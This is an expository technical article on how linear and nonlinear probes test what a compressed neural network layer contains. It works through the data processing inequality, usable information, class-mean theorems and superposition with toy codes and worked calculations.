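# Linear and nonlinear probes as tests of what a compressed neural network layer contains

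## What a probe measures and what a bottleneck layer does

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a labelled property of a neural network's input from the network's activations at one layer. For example, a probe might predict whether an input sentence is a question. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe does better than chance on sentences outside its training set, the activations at that layer contain information about the property.

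Most probes are linear, and a linear probe sometimes fails on a layer even though it succeeds on the layers before and after it. For example, a network might have a wide layer, a narrow layer and another wide layer. If half the test sentences are questions, a linear probe might tell questions from other sentences with 98% accuracy in the first wide layer, 50% in the narrow layer and 97% in the second wide layer. (These figures are invented, but the pattern does occur.) The second wide layer's only input is the narrow layer's output, so the narrow layer must still contain the information, but in a form the linear probe cannot read.

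### Layers, codes and probes

A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation vector for that input, and its length is the layer's dimension, or width. A bottleneck layer has fewer dimensions, or less capacity, than the layers around it, and the signal must pass through it. Its activation vector is called the code. The part of the network that produces the code is the encoder, and the part that takes the code as input is the decoder. If the decoder estimates the original activations or input, its estimate is called the reconstruction.

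A narrow layer is a bottleneck only if information has no other route to later layers. Inside each block, the image classifier ResNet-50 reduces the number of channels and then increases it again, but it also adds the block's input to the block's output. A concept that a probe finds after such a block may therefore have bypassed the narrow layers. In a transformer, a later layer can draw information from other words in the text, so the code has to include the narrow layer's activations at every position the later layer draws from.

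Width alone is also a poor guide to how tight a bottleneck is. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, fitted decoders to single layers of nine image networks and measured the fraction of the variance in each layer's input that the decoders could reconstruct from its output. For four ResNet-50 layers of the same shape, each mapping 1,152 numbers to 128, the fractions were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The number of directions that hold 98% of the input's variance, divided by the output width, was a better predictor than the ratio of input width to output width. A ninefold narrowing loses little information if the inputs hardly vary in most of their dimensions.

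For a yes-or-no property, the usual linear probe is logistic regression. With activation vector $h$, weights $w$ and constant $b$, it gives the probability

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If $h = (2, -1)$, $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, then $w \cdot h + b = 0.5$ and the probability is about 0.62. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is the set of points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a small neural network that adds at least one nonlinear layer before the final sum, for example $w_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, so its boundary can bend. Fitting the logistic probe is a convex problem, so the optimizer can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. An MLP probe has no such guarantee, so a poor score may reflect poor training.

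### Four ways to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of labels a probe predicts correctly, and its chance level depends on the mix of classes. If 80 of 100 test sentences are statements, a probe that always predicts "statement" scores 80% without using any information from the layer.

AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, and chance level is 0.5. Suppose two questions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two statements score 0.6 and 0.2. The question scores higher in three of the four question-statement pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

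The common measure for numerical properties and for reconstructions is $R^2 = 1 - \text{MSE}/\text{Var}$, where MSE is the mean squared error and Var is the variance of the true values. If the true values are 0, 2 and 4 and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3, the MSE is 2/3, the variance is 8/3, and $R^2$ is 0.75. Predicting the mean every time gives an $R^2$ of zero. Spiridonov and colleagues note that $R^2$ weights high-variance directions more than a measure of information does. A reconstruction with an $R^2$ of 0.99 can therefore have dropped a concept that accounted for very little variance.

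Log loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit per example, while one that always gives it 0.9 has a log loss of about 0.15 bits.

### What a reconstruction proves about its code

Write $Y$ for the label, $C$ for the code and $R$ for the reconstruction. The mutual information $I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y|C)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the label; $H$ is Shannon's entropy, his measure of uncertainty. If the decoder computes $R$ from $C$ alone, the data processing inequality holds:

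$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;C)$$

No computation on the code can add information about the label. The lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) include a short proof for the case where $R = g(C)$. $C$ determines $g(C)$, so $H(Y|C) = H(Y|C, g(C))$. Discarding $C$ cannot lower the uncertainty about $Y$, so $H(Y|C, g(C)) \le H(Y|g(C))$. Subtracting $H(Y|C)$ and $H(Y|g(C))$ from $H(Y)$ gives $I(Y;g(C)) \le I(Y;C)$. The two sides are equal when $g$ is one-to-one, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* shows, so a reversible change of format loses no information.

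If a probe succeeds on the reconstruction, the decoder and that probe together form a function that takes only the code as input and predicts the label equally well, so the information the probe used must be in the code. The decoder's weights may hold general knowledge about sentences, but the code is its only source of information about a particular held-out sentence. If a concept can't be read from the reconstruction, the code may still contain it, because the decoder may have discarded it.

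The inequality also describes what an ideal classifier could achieve, whereas probes learn from limited data. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove that processing the input of the best possible classifier can never lower its error rate. They also study a classifier that estimates the centre of each of two classes from training samples and picks the nearer one. For this classifier, projecting the input to fewer dimensions while keeping the difference between the classes intact lowers their approximation of the error at every finite sample size. With 50 examples per class and a class separation of 4 in their units, their formula gives about 14% error in 1,000 dimensions and about 4% after projection to 100. The best achievable error is 2.3% in both cases. Probe scores from a wide layer and a narrow one can therefore differ by ten percentage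 points just because training data is limited, even when both layers hold the concept in the same linear format.

### Why Shannon information does not settle the question

By the data processing inequality, no layer of a network holds more information about the label than the raw input does, so there would be no reason to compute later layers if only the amount of information mattered. This observation motivated linear probes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) give the example of a photograph of the savannah that may contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain that bit. A hex dump, the raw listing of the file's bytes, contains it too, but a person could use only the photograph in time to escape. Alain and Bengio conclude that computational convenience matters as well as entropy.

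On this view, layers put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so the natural measure is how well a linear classifier would do at each earlier layer. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on the 1,000-class ImageNet task fell almost without a reversal, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, even though the information about the label could only fall or stay level. In a small digit classifier, the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% even before training, and most of that drop came from the first ReLU. The weights were still random and held no information about digits, but they spread the pixels out in a way that suits a linear classifier.

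Alain and Bengio are less careful about this later in the same paper, where they describe inserting probes as a way to test whether a layer contains any information about a factor. A linear probe can show that such information is present, but not that it is absent.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) instead argued that probing should estimate mutual information. It used the data processing inequality to show that, under a mild assumption, the word representations inside the language model BERT contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) took this as evidence that mutual information is the wrong target. They suggested representing each sentence in the language by a unique number. That number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's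 representation of the sentence, but it is nearly useless. The objection seems decisive for comparing layers, but mutual information remains the right quantity for the narrower question of whether a bottleneck destroyed information.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a quantity that depends on the reader. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, from $X$ to $Y$ is the drop in the best log loss that the family can achieve once it sees $X$:

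$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[\varnothing](y)] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[x](y)]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to label $y$ given input $x$, and $\varnothing$ stands for no input. The family $\mathcal{V}$ must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. A linear probe can ignore its input by setting its weights to zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If it contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$, up to scaling. Many of the scores that practitioners already report are therefore measures of usable information.

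Usable information can rise from one layer to the next. For example, four equally common sentences might have the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4, with sentences 2 and 3 being questions. The code determines whether a sentence is a question, so the mutual information between code and label is one bit. An upward slope in a logistic probe on the code helps on sentences 1 and 3 but does at least as much harm on 2 and 4. A downward slope helps on 2 and 4 but does at least as much harm on 1 and 3. The best the probe can do is predict a probability of one half for every sentence. Its log loss is then one bit, the same as with no input, so the linear usable information is zero. If the next layer computes $(c - 2.5)^2$ from the code $c$, the four values become 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. Any threshold between 0.25 and 2.25 now separates the classes, so the linear usable information rises to one bit, even though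 the layer received no information beyond $c$.

The data processing inequality fails here because linear probes cannot square their input. Applying a probe $f$ to the later layer is equivalent to applying the combined function "square, then $f$" to the code, which is in the family of all functions but not in the family of linear probes. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, but a language classifier can use only the plain text.

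The four-sentence code also shows how the scores can conflict. The raw code has an AUC of 0.5 and zero linear usable information, yet a threshold between 1 and 2 labels three of the four sentences correctly. Accuracy can therefore be above chance even when the linear log loss is no better than guessing.

Subtracting a probe's held-out log loss from the entropy of the labels estimates the usable information for that probe's family. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, interpret this difference as a lower bound on Shannon information, which is loose when the probe is weak. They tested a 24-layer speech model on recognizing 76 words. The linear estimate peaked in the middle layers, although the true information cannot rise with depth. When they used the rest of the network as the probe and trained it together with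 the final linear layer, the estimates for the early layers were higher, because those layers already contained the word information in nonlinear form. Both interpretations are sound if the probe family is reported with the number. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. How large a probe to allow remains in dispute.

### Present, linearly represented, linearly accessible

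A concept is present in a code if some function of the code, however complex, predicts it better than chance. This is the weakest claim people make about a layer, and it can be impossible to refute by experiment. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss a relevant example, pseudorandom generators, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A generator's secret seed determines every bit of its output, but without the seed no feasible algorithm can tell that output from true randomness. A network is unlikely to encrypt its concepts this way, but because it could, a failed MLP probe, even a large one, is only evidence that a concept is absent, not proof.

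The other two terms, linear representation and linear accessibility, differ less obviously. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines features as linearly represented when each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $a_i$ and the activation vector $h$ is the weighted sum $\sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the feature's value. Features are linearly accessible when each has a probe direction $b_i$ such that $b_i \cdot h$ lies within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of $z_i$ on every input considered. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, because the probe for feature $i$ also picks up $z_j (b_i \cdot a_j)$ from every other active feature $j$. An influential 2022 account by Elhage and colleagues treated linear accessibility as following from linear representation.

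A two-dimensional code for three features can contain information that a linear probe cannot recover exactly. Suppose the features' directions are 120 degrees apart and at most one feature is on at a time, with value 1. The four possible codes (one for each feature, and zero when all are off) are distinct, so a lookup table recovers every feature exactly. The three directions add up to zero, so without a constant term, a linear probe that outputs 1 for its target feature must give outputs that sum to -1 for the other two. Even with a constant term, the linear probe with the smallest worst-case error outputs 5/6 where it should output 1, and is off by 1/6 on the other codes as well. A threshold at one half would still classify all four codes correctly, so "linearly accessible" means little unless the task and the accuracy are stated. If all three features can be on together, the code for "all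 on" is the zero vector, the same as for "all off", so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell the two apart.

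## Why a linear probe can fail when nothing has been lost

In a network with just six ReLUs, a linear probe can succeed on the wide layer, fall to chance on the code, and succeed again on the reconstruction, even though the bottleneck loses no information. The network is small enough to check by hand, and it shows which property of the code makes the probe fail.

### Four points on a line

Suppose a wide layer holds two independent properties of a sentence. Food, $s$, is +1 if the sentence mentions food and -1 if it doesn't. Country, $c$, is 1 if the sentence names a country and 0 if it doesn't. Each property splits the sentences evenly, so the four combinations are equally common. In the wide layer each property has its own coordinate, and a linear probe gets both right every time. The encoder then squeezes them into a single number:

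$$x = \text{ReLU}(3s - 2c) - \text{ReLU}(-3s - 2c)$$

For a food sentence with no country, the first term is 3 and the second is 0, so $x = 3$. Naming a country lowers the first term to 1. For sentences without food, the first term is 0 and the second makes $x$ equal to -3 with no country or -1 with one.

| Food $s$ | Country $c$ | Code $x$ | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
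| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| -1 | 0 | -3 | 3 |

The sign of $x$ gives food and its distance from zero gives country. The values of $x$ are the codes 1 to 4 from the earlier example about questions, shifted and stretched, so we should expect a linear probe to have trouble reading country. Unlike in that example, $x$ also holds a second property, food, which a linear probe reads perfectly.

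A logistic probe for country fails for the same reason as before. The country sentences sit at 1 and -1, so any slope that lowers the loss at one of these points raises it by at least as much at the other. The same is true of the sentences at 3 and -3. For example, with a slope of $w = 0.5$ and a constant of $b = 0$, the average log loss is 1.21 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probe that ignores $x$. The AUC is again 0.5.

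A single threshold, here at -2, still labels 75% of the sentences correctly. Logistic regression does not favor this threshold, but it can end up there by chance. On a finite sample, the fitted slope $w$ and constant $b$ are both small random numbers, so the boundary, at $-b/w$, can be almost anywhere. For a large random training sample, a first-order calculation gives 75% accuracy on a balanced test set in about one run in six, 25% in another one in six, and 50% in the rest. Accuracy far below chance therefore does not necessarily mean that the probe's training code has a bug.

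The decoder restores both properties exactly:

$$s = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - \text{ReLU}(x-1) - 1, \qquad c = \frac{3 - |x|}{2}$$

At $x = 3$ the first formula gives $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$, and at $x = -1$ it gives $0 - 0 - 1 = -1$. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the decoder needs four ReLUs in all, and a linear probe on its output is right every time. A nonlinear probe doesn't need the decoder, because an MLP with two hidden units can compute $2 - |x|$, which is 1 for country sentences and -1 for the others. One hidden unit isn't enough, because its output can only rise or only fall as $x$ increases.

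### What the class means decide

The cancellation between 1 and -1 is an instance of a general theorem. In *LEACE*, a paper on removing concepts from activations, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that if every class has the same average activation vector, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss it would have if every example in the class sat at the class mean. If the class means coincide, the probe gives the same output at all of them, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

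They also proved the converse for log loss. If the best logistic probe does no better than a constant, the class means must be equal, or equivalently, every coordinate of the code must have zero covariance with the label. With unlimited data, then, a logistic probe at chance is evidence only about the class means. The classes may still differ in other ways that a nonlinear probe can detect, such as the spread or shape of their points.

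The theorem does not cover accuracy, because counting errors is not a convex loss. A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy on four points on a line, and much more on other codes. Suppose every negative example has the code 0, while nine in ten positive examples have the code 1 and the tenth has the code -9. The -9 cancels the nine 1s, so both class means are 0, and with balanced classes the best logistic probe has a log loss of exactly 1 bit. Yet a threshold at one half labels 95% of the examples correctly, and ranking by the raw code gives an AUC of 0.9. A report that a linear probe is at chance is therefore incomplete unless it states the training loss and the metric.

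The probe's exact chance score also depends on the mix of sentences. If 70% of the sentences mention food instead of half, the average code is 0.4 for country sentences and 1.2 for the others. A probe with a negative slope then reaches an AUC of 0.7, although the encoder has not changed. A correlation between food and country would have a similar effect, since the probe could then predict country from food. A linear score somewhat above chance may reflect only the mix of sentences in the test set, so it does not mean that part of the concept has a linear format by design.

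An encoder without ReLUs could not have hidden country from a linear probe here. If $x = 3s - 2c$, the codes are 3, 1, -3 and -5, the class means differ by 2, and a linear probe reaches an AUC of 0.75. An affine encoder, which computes only weighted sums plus constants, can make the class means equal only by discarding the direction in which they differed. This removes the concept if that direction held the only copy, but if the wide layer also held a nonlinear copy, such as one that depends on a distance, the encoder can drop the linear copy and keep the nonlinear one.

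Classes of natural images can have equal means and still be distinguishable. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) edited image datasets so that all classes had the same average image. A ship from one dataset still looked like a ship after the edit. Networks trained on the edited images could still learn the classes, though they learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss.

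### Why the decoder has to be nonlinear

Let $z$ be the code and $D(z)$ the reconstruction. A linear probe on the reconstruction computes $w \cdot D(z) + b$. If the decoder is affine, so that $D(z) = Az + a$ for a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $a$, this becomes

$$w \cdot (Az + a) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot z + (w \cdot a + b)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the code plus a constant, which is a linear probe on the code. For example, if a decoder turns $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(z_1 + z_2,\ 2z_1,\ z_2 - 1)$ and a probe on its output has weights 1, -0.5 and 2 and constant 0.5, the probe's score is $3z_2 - 1.5$. A linear probe on the code can compute the same score. The two probes give every sentence the same score, so their accuracy, AUC and log loss are identical.

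The best linear probe on the code therefore does at least as well as the best linear probe on an affine reconstruction. The covariance condition implies the same limit. Belrose and colleagues show that an affine map multiplies the covariance between activations and label by its matrix, so if that covariance is zero at the code, it is also zero in an affine reconstruction. If a linear probe's score shows a real drop at the code and a real recovery in the reconstruction, the decoder must be nonlinear.

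The decoder is everything between the two points where the probes are applied. Principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data onto its directions of greatest variance, has an affine decoder. The decoder from an autoencoder's last hidden layer is also affine if the output layer is a plain weighted sum, however many ReLUs come earlier. A dip at that last hidden layer is therefore suspect. In a transformer, however, the normalisation step at the start of the next block usually divides the vector by a measure of its own size, which is already a nonlinear operation.

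A small amount of nonlinearity can make the class readable by a linear probe. Applying a single ReLU to the four-point code gives the values 0, 0, 1 and 3. The class means become 0.5 for country and 1.5 for the rest, and a linear probe reaches an AUC of 0.625. A linear probe given both $x$ and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ separates the classes perfectly, because $|x| = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$. The result can therefore depend on whether someone recorded the activations before or after the nonlinearity.

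### When an affine decoder seems to bring the concept back

Sometimes the scores differ even though the decoder is affine. The change of format can't explain the difference then, and the most likely cause is how the probe was fitted.

Some software for logistic regression, including the Python library scikit-learn, penalizes large weights by default, and the effect of the penalty depends on the scale of the activations. For example, suppose a one-dimensional code is 0.01 for positive examples and -0.01 for negative ones, and the decoder multiplies it by 100. If a penalty of 0.05 times the squared weight is added to the average log loss (in natural units), the best weight on the reconstruction is about 1.63. The probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.84, and the log loss is 0.26 bits. On the code, a weight of 163 would give the same predictions, but the penalty would be ten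 thousand times as large. The best weight is instead 0.05, which gives a probability of 0.5001 and a log loss of 1.00 bits, so the probe appears to perform at chance. The AUC is 1 in both cases, so comparing it with the log loss reveals the problem. With several dimensions the AUC can suffer too, because the penalty pushes the probe towards coordinates that happen to have large values. Giving every coordinate the same variance mostly fixes this scaling problem. Stopping the training early has much the same effect as a penalty.

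Too few examples can also make a linear probe do worse before an affine decoder than after it. The decoder adds no new directions, but it may shrink those that hold only noise, which helps a penalised probe trained on little data. This difference should fade with more data, while one due to format would remain.

The other explanation is that the second probe's input was never a function of the code alone. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad example, a digit classifier with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each and a skip connection around the first half. The network was too deep to train without the skip connection. Adding it made training work, but probes showed that the first half remained unused. Its weights were not zero, but it held no usable copy of the digit's identity, which the later layers got from the skip connection. A linear probe therefore fails inside that segment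 and succeeds after it, just as it would if the concept had changed format and changed back. Probing the two layers can't distinguish these cases, so the reconstruction has to be computed from the code alone.

### Two sparse features in one dimension

A linear classifier fails to recover country from the four-point code. The best-known small example of a hidden feature shows a milder effect, although writers often use it to make the same point.

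Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be independent features that are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, stored in opposite directions along one axis as $h = f_1 - f_2$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small autoencoders with a ReLU output to compress two features into one dimension. When the features were dense (often active), the networks stored one and dropped the other. When the features were sparse and of similar importance, the networks switched abruptly to storing both in opposite directions. With a linear output, storing more features than dimensions never helped in their setting of independent features, which fits the argument about affine decoders.

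Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, work out how well different decoders read $f_1$ from $h$. Write $v = p(1-p)$ for the variance of each feature. The covariance of $f_1$ with $h$ is $v$ and the variance of $h$ is $2v$, so the best linear regression has

$$R^2 = \frac{v^2}{v \cdot 2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $p$. A ReLU decoder that outputs $\text{ReLU}(h)$ is wrong only if both features are active, when $h$ is 0 and $f_1$ is 1. That happens with probability $p^2$, so

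$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.1$ the variance is 0.09, and the table below gives the results. The last row is for the best possible decoder, which outputs the average of $f_1$ among inputs with the same code.

| Decoder | Output at $h = 1, 0, -1$ | Mean squared error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear regression | 0.6, 0.1, -0.4 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| $\text{ReLU}(h)$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.010 | 0.889 |
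| Best possible | 1, 0.012, 0 | 0.0099 | 0.890 |

The linear probe misses half of the feature as measured by $R^2$, but most of its squared error comes from predicting the wrong size, such as -0.4 when the feature is absent. The order of the outputs is mostly right, and the AUC of the raw code is 0.955. A threshold at $h = 1/2$ misclassifies $f_1$ only when both features are active, which happens in 1% of cases, and the ReLU decoder errs in the same cases. Always answering "absent" would be wrong in 10% of cases.

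A logistic probe does even better than these scores suggest. With a constant of about -4.4 and a very large slope, its outputs match the true probabilities, which are close to 1 at $h = 1$, 0.012 at $h = 0$ and close to 0 at $h = -1$. The code removes 0.39 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $f_1$, and logistic regression with no penalty on the slope can use nearly all of that information. Shi and colleagues conclude from this code that a low linear score need not mean that a feature is absent. They are right, but the low score here is an $R^2$, and a linear classifier trained on the same activations will not fail.

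Sparsity affects the ReLU decoder more than the linear one. At $p = 1/3$ both have an $R^2$ of 0.5, and for features that are active more often, the linear regression has the higher $R^2$. At $p = 1/2$ the linear regression is the best possible decoder, so its $R^2$ of 0.5 reflects information missing from the code. The same score can therefore result from a poor choice of decoder at one sparsity and from lost information at another.

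### Linear and non-linear superposition

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds by the decoder needed to recover the features. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and some decoder recovers every feature with an $R^2$ of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. A feature in the set is in linear superposition if a linear decoder reaches that $R^2$, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder does.

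Under this definition, whether features are in superposition, and which kind, depends on the tolerance. With $p = 0.1$, the two opposite features are in non-linear superposition at a tolerance of 0.2, because the ReLU decoder reaches an $R^2$ of 0.8 and no linear decoder does. At a tolerance of 0.5 they are in linear superposition, and at 0.05 they are not in superposition. Because the definition uses $R^2$, a linear classifier may still work on features in non-linear superposition, so a paper that reports many such features has not yet shown that ordinary linear probes would miss them.

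Linear superposition is possible because real features are not independent. If they were, a layer with $m$ dimensions could give perfect linear readings of at most $m$ of them. But if two features always occur together with equal values, and the layer stores them as $h = f_1 + f_2$, then $h/2$ recovers both exactly, even though they share the same direction. Their overlap, which would be noise if the features were independent, contributes to the correct reading. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

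One test of the idea on text used an autoencoder whose inputs recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Because the inputs are words, the true features are known, which is almost never the case inside a language model. The names of the months had overlapping directions, yet a linear decoder read them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. In one version with an 800-dimensional code, using a cut-off of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. So both formats can exist in the same layer, and a linear probe's success on common concepts is poor evidence that it would work for rare ones.

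Context also helped the autoencoder reconstruct some rare words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from an input that contained only that word, but it did better on 81% of the validation passages that contained it, because related words added to the signal. The linear part of such a code therefore partly detects the words that tend to appear with a given word. A ReLU with a negative constant suppressed false positives in passages that had the related words but not "Beatles".

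A tighter bottleneck can make a code more linear. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations form a circle. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder learned the same solution as a purely linear one. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged the features in pairs with opposite directions and used its ReLUs to filter out the interference. Part of the explanation is that the linear solution needs smaller weights. Its squared weights add up to about $m$, the number of dimensions, whereas filtering needs a total of roughly one per feature, so a penalty on large weights favours the linear solution. This result depends on the features being correlated, and it comes from small autoencoders. The next section covers how the required width grows for sparse features without such correlations.

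### Three directions in a plane

In the earlier layout, three features have directions 120 degrees apart. If each feature is either on or off, the eight possible patterns give only seven distinct codes. "All three on" has the same code as "all off", so no decoder can tell those two patterns apart.

If exactly one feature is on, a simple ReLU decoder recovers it exactly at any strength $t$. Multiplying the code by the three directions gives $t$ for the active feature and $-t/2$ for the other two, and the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. With two features on at strength 1, the same decoder outputs one half for each of them instead of 1. The error comes from the decoder, because a different decoder recovers every value exactly from the same code, provided that at least one feature is off. It multiplies the code by the three directions and then by 2/3, which gives each feature's value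 minus the average of all three, and then subtracts the smallest of these numbers from each.

If all three features are on, this better decoder also fails, as does any other. The encoder discards any amount added equally to all three features. For features with graded strengths, the patterns (0.7, 0.2, 0) and (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) therefore have the same code, since they differ by 0.2 in every feature. Even an MLP probe with unlimited size and data could not distinguish them.

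How much the collision matters depends on how often all three features are on. If each is on independently with probability 0.1, all three are on in about 1 in 1,000 inputs, and the collision removes about 2% of the information about any one feature. If each is on independently half the time, a quarter of all inputs have the ambiguous code, and the collision removes a quarter of the information about each feature.

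Here the linear classifier does as well as any probe, so long as the features are on less than half the time. When the first feature is on, the code's component along that feature's direction is 1 if no other feature is on, 0.5 if one other is on, and 0 if all are on. When the first feature is off, the component is 0 or less. A threshold at one quarter therefore classifies seven of the eight patterns correctly and fails only when all the features are on. The probe gap in accuracy is zero, and the remaining error is a true loss. For country in the four-point code, by contrast, the probe gap is as large as it can be and the loss is zero. The linear score alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

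### Which codes defeat a linear classifier

The table compares the codes worked through above. For the two sparse codes, each feature is on with probability 0.1, so a probe that always answered "absent" would score 90%.

| Code and property | Accuracy of best threshold | AUC of linear probe | Linear $R^2$ | Best $R^2$ of any decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, country | 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
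| Four points, food | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Two opposite directions | 99% | 0.955 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Three directions at 120 degrees | 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Elhage and colleagues describe a code that falls between these extremes. It packs two numbers $u$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, into one. The encoder rounds $u$ down to one of $Z$ steps and uses $y$ to set the position within that step. With $Z = 3$, a linear regression predicts $y$ with an $R^2$ of only 1/9, and a linear probe for whether $y$ exceeds one half has an AUC of 0.67. With $Z = 10$ these fall to 0.01 and 0.55, although $y$ can still be recovered exactly. Elhage and colleagues think that networks are unlikely to use such codes widely.

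A quadratic probe, which can also use squares and products of the activations, often finds what a linear probe misses. Quirke and Belrose extended the theorem about class means to polynomials. A quadratic probe is at chance under log loss only if the classes have the same means and covariances. Each higher degree adds another set of averages that must match. In the four-point code, the average of $x^2$ is 1 for country sentences and 9 for the others, so the quadratic score $5 - x^2$ separates them perfectly.

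Quadratic probes can also miss information that a larger network can use. When Quirke and Belrose edited an image dataset so that all classes had equal means and covariances, two modern image networks at first learned very slowly. After about 16 epochs their loss fell sharply, and it ended lower than on the original images. Because the edit changed each class differently, it had added new information about the class to the higher-order statistics, which the networks eventually learned to use. The experiment is an unusual one to generalise from, but it shows that a larger network can learn a great deal from a dataset even when a quadratic probe can learn nothing from it.

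With balanced and independent features, these code shapes put a logistic probe at chance:

- Magnitude: the label depends on the distance from a point along one axis, as country does in the four-point code. The trained 64-unit network discussed later has a concept of this general kind.
- Radius: one class lies near a centre and the other in a ring or shell around it. If the classes form circles of radius 1 and 3, the best straight line still gets about 70% right. The squared distance from the centre separates them.
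- XOR: the label says whether two features differ. With both features coded as +1 or -1, the four combinations are the corners of a square, and each class occupies two opposite corners. The best line gets three corners right, and the product of the two features gets all four. If the label is instead the product of three such features, the covariances match as well and a quadratic probe also fails.

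Other shapes blur a linear regression but leave a linear classifier nearly or fully intact:

- Sparse features in opposite pairs, or in a triangle, where the linear reading has the wrong size but mostly the right order.
- A property that sets the sign of a coordinate while something else sets its size, like food in the four-point code. The regression's $R^2$ is 0.8 because it tries to predict +1 from both 1 and 3, yet a threshold at zero never errs.

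## How narrow a layer can be before linear reading fails

The codes above held two or three features. A layer in a language model may hold far more features than it has dimensions, with only a few active on any one input. How well a linear probe reads one of these features depends on the layer's width and on how many features are active at once. The width required also depends on whether the probe must be right on every possible input or only on nearly all of them.

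### Interference as a sum of overlaps

Suppose a layer with $d$ dimensions holds $m$ features, and let $z$ be the list of their values on one input. At most $k$ of these values are nonzero. If the features are linearly represented, the code is the weighted sum from earlier, now written $h = Az$, with the directions $a_j$ as the columns of $A$. The output of feature $i$'s probe vector $b_i$ then splits into two parts:

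$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The sum depends on the overlaps between the probe vector and the other features' directions, so two features' directions can lie close together without harming the reading. With $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (1, 1)$, the probe vectors $b_1 = (1, -1)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$ read both features exactly. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which linear reading works even though all the features' directions nearly coincide and each is nearly orthogonal to its own probe vector. These constructions need long vectors. If every direction and probe vector has length 1 and the tolerance is small, each probe vector must nearly match its own feature's direction, and different features' directions must be nearly orthogonal.

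Probe vectors can remove all interference only if the number of features $m$ is at most the number of dimensions $d$. The overlaps $b_i \cdot a_j$ form the matrix $B^\top A$, whose rank is at most $d$. With zero interference, this matrix would be the identity, which has rank $m$.

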